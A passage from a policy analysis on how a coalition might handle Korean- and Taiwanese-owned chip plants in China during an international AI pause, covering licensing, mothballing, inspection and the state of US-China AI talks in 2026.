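**Selling the plants** would free the owners from the hostage problem, but it would hand the machines and most of the trained staff to China. The coalition could keep some leverage by controlling spare parts, but it could not get the plants back if the pause failed. A sale would also be slow. Even when relations were better, SK Hynix needed fourteen months to take over the Dalian plant after agreeing to buy it. In a crisis, Chinese buyers could wait for the price to fall.

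### What Seoul and Taipei would accept

Seoul would almost certainly accept maintenance-only licences, since it has lobbied for years to keep the plants supplied. It might well accept inspection too, if Beijing agreed to let the inspectors in. Its main concern would be protecting Samsung's and SK Hynix's manufacturing secrets, so it would prefer inspectors to count what passes through the gate and take samples rather than study recipes on the production line.

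On the earlier illustrative estimate, with an elasticity of 0.5, mothballing all three Korean-owned plants would cost SK Hynix about US$12 billion in revenue a quarter. The US$39 billion that the US CHIPS Act set aside for manufacturing grants would cover about nine months of such losses. Samsung's memory revenue would rise on the same assumptions, so Seoul could in theory tax Samsung to compensate SK Hynix, but that would be hard to defend politically. Without firm promises of compensation, Seoul would probably refuse to support a halt.

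Seoul would resist removing machines unless it already expected to lose the plants, because its companies would pay for the damage and its citizens in China would face retaliation. It would probably also reject a sale of the Xi'an or Wuxi plants, because South Korea restricts exports of the production technology involved and the buyer would almost certainly be a direct competitor.

Taipei has little at stake in Nanjing, so it would probably accept mothballing or the removal of key machines unless it expected Beijing to retaliate against Taiwan. A sale would give a Chinese company more 16 nm capacity. The technical loss would be modest, since SMIC already makes more advanced chips, but a Taiwanese government would find it hard to justify the transfer during an enforced pause.

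### If China refuses the pause

If China refused, the coalition could not expect Beijing to admit inspectors, and selling the plants would strengthen the country it was trying to restrain. The remaining options are maintenance-only licences, mothballing, and removing or disabling machines.

Shutting the plants at once would do little to slow Chinese AI soon enough to matter. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. Xi'an could probably run for well over a year on its stocks and Chinese parts, and Chinese AI developers are not short of its storage chips or of Wuxi's ordinary DRAM. The coalition would also raise world memory prices and anger Seoul.

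It would make more sense to cut off Chinese-owned fabs and keep the four plants supplied for maintenance. The MATCH Act would make a partly similar distinction by banning servicing for named Chinese companies.

The main danger in this approach is that China could use the plants' machines to help SMIC. Plants making advanced DRAM or 16 nm logic use the same general type of lithography machine as SMIC's 7 nm lines. If ASML stopped supporting SMIC, Chinese engineers could try to keep its lines going with lasers and other parts from Wuxi or Nanjing. That would help AI training much more directly than the plants' own chips do. ASML engineers who come to repair a scanner could tell the coalition if it was gone, but most of them are Chinese, and Beijing could order them not to report what they saw.

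If the owners also kept one month of spare parts at the plants instead of twelve, a seized plant would fall to half its output eleven months sooner, whatever the rate of wear. The owners would dislike this, because a late delivery could then stop a production line, but it would probably be a reasonable trade-off for keeping the plants open.

The coalition could announce in advance that it would keep supplying the plants unless a machine was moved, exports were blocked or staff were prevented from leaving. Beijing would then have a reason not to interfere with the plants, and Seoul would know what to expect. Disabling the scanners would be a last resort if a seizure seemed imminent, and the coalition would have to weigh the benefit of disabling a few dozen machines against the risk to the people sent to do it.

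Beijing could also retaliate by restoring its suspended ban on metal exports to the United States. In late November 2026 it extended the suspension only until 27 January 2027. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, a Washington policy organisation, interpreted the move as "an extension of the suspension of US-specific restrictions", with general licensing still in force, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026).

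Chinese law could also deter the owners from cooperating. Shortly before the December summit in Miami, three US government bodies warned companies that new Chinese rules allow asset seizures and exit bans. The warning also covered companies that check their supply chains, so even an owner that counted its own wafers for the coalition might be at risk. China's Commerce Ministry said the rules were not aimed at any particular country (Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026)).

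### If China agrees on conditions

If China agreed to pause in return for something, inspection would become possible. Beijing would still be reluctant to admit foreign inspectors to SMIC, CXMT or a large data centre straight away. The foreign-owned plants would be an easier place to start, because their owners are used to reporting to foreign governments and the sites are less likely to hold Chinese state secrets.

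The plants would also be a good place to test inspection methods. SK Hynix knows how many wafers its Wuxi plant makes, so inspectors could check their own count against a reliable figure before they went to a Chinese company's fab. They could also test whether they can tell HBM wafers from ordinary ones. At TSMC's Nanjing plant, they could practise inspecting logic chip production by checking the masks, since a plant can only print designs it has masks for. TSMC's Chinese customers would want guarantees that their designs would stay confidential.

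Beijing might stop there. Open access to Wuxi would reveal almost nothing about the sites that matter most, which are Huawei's suppliers and the data centres where Chinese companies train their models. The coalition would need a timetable for extending inspections to Chinese-owned fabs and data centres, and it should treat delay as a breach. China would ask for access in return. The INF Treaty was reciprocal, with American inspectors at the gates of a missile plant in Votkinsk, Russia, and Soviet inspectors outside one in Magna, Utah. Beijing might ask to visit an HBM factory in South Korea, which would make Seoul far less enthusiastic.

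Rewards could start with supplies and services that the coalition can stop providing, such as parts, materials and repairs, perhaps guaranteed for more than a year at a time. New machines should come later, because nobody can take them back if China leaves the pause. Of these, equipment for the NAND plants would be safest, because extra storage would ease China's likely shortage but do little for AI training. The empty building at Dalian would be an obvious place to put it. New tools for Wuxi would be riskier, because DRAM capacity would become useful for AI if China solved its problems with stacking.

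These rewards might not be worth much to Beijing. Machines for Dalian would benefit SK Hynix before they benefited any Chinese company, and Beijing would probably prefer equipment for YMTC. Concessions on the plants could be part of a larger offer that included access to AI chips for approved uses or an easing of other controls, but they would hardly be enough by themselves.

MIRI's draft could also give Beijing a say over American equipment for Samsung's and SK Hynix's factories in South Korea, depending on whether the final definition covered HBM. Even among members, sales of machines for making AI chips would need the consent of a council, which would consider the risk that the buyer might divert the machines or leave the agreement. At first, only the United States and China would sit on the council. Scher and colleagues allow for other influential states to join, and South Korea would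 have a strong case for a seat and good reason to insist on one before signing.

If China later left the agreement, it would probably expel the inspectors first. The coalition could stop licences the same day, and the plants would then be in much the same position as in the refusal case, except that they would also have any new machines already delivered. MIRI's draft accepts a similar risk on a larger scale. It acknowledges that a country might need a decade or more to build up AI infrastructure if existing chips and their supply chain were gone, but it lets both survive under monitoring so that people can keep using today's AI.

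### What the US-China talks on AI have covered

Neither government has publicly proposed anything like this. They have an official dialogue on AI, though they count its meetings differently. China's Commerce Ministry says Vice-Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the first one in September 2026, during the eighth round of trade talks in New York (华尔街见闻's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*). The US administration described the next meeting, in November, as the inaugural one (Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*).

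In September the two teams discussed AI's risks and public benefits. They agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about major AI incidents and to meet again before the end of the year (聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*). They chose 27 November for the second round. Bessent said possible topics included AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups. In a speech on 10 November he said he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

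Chips and factories do not appear in these accounts. The Commerce Ministry's list of trade topics for the September round includes tariff cuts, new councils for trade and investment, and an extension of the truce, but not chip controls (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). At the Shenzhen summit, neither Trump's opening remarks nor the Chinese account mentioned AI chips (Head Topics, *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*).

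Bessent reported only one new AI commitment from Shenzhen, that humans should always take part in major military decisions that use AI. It was not in any written statement (VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*), and neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it (TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). A pause would need much more than that. Chris McGuire, the former US official who has argued for stronger equipment controls, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow (VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*). Trump has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

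Bessent and He lead the trade talks as well as the dialogue, so they could link an AI commitment to a trade concession in a future bargain. But Bessent does not control the plants' licences, which come from the Commerce Department, and he has publicly complained about that department's delays in restricting some Nvidia chips. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami on 14 and 15 December, about two weeks before the plants' 2026 licences expire.
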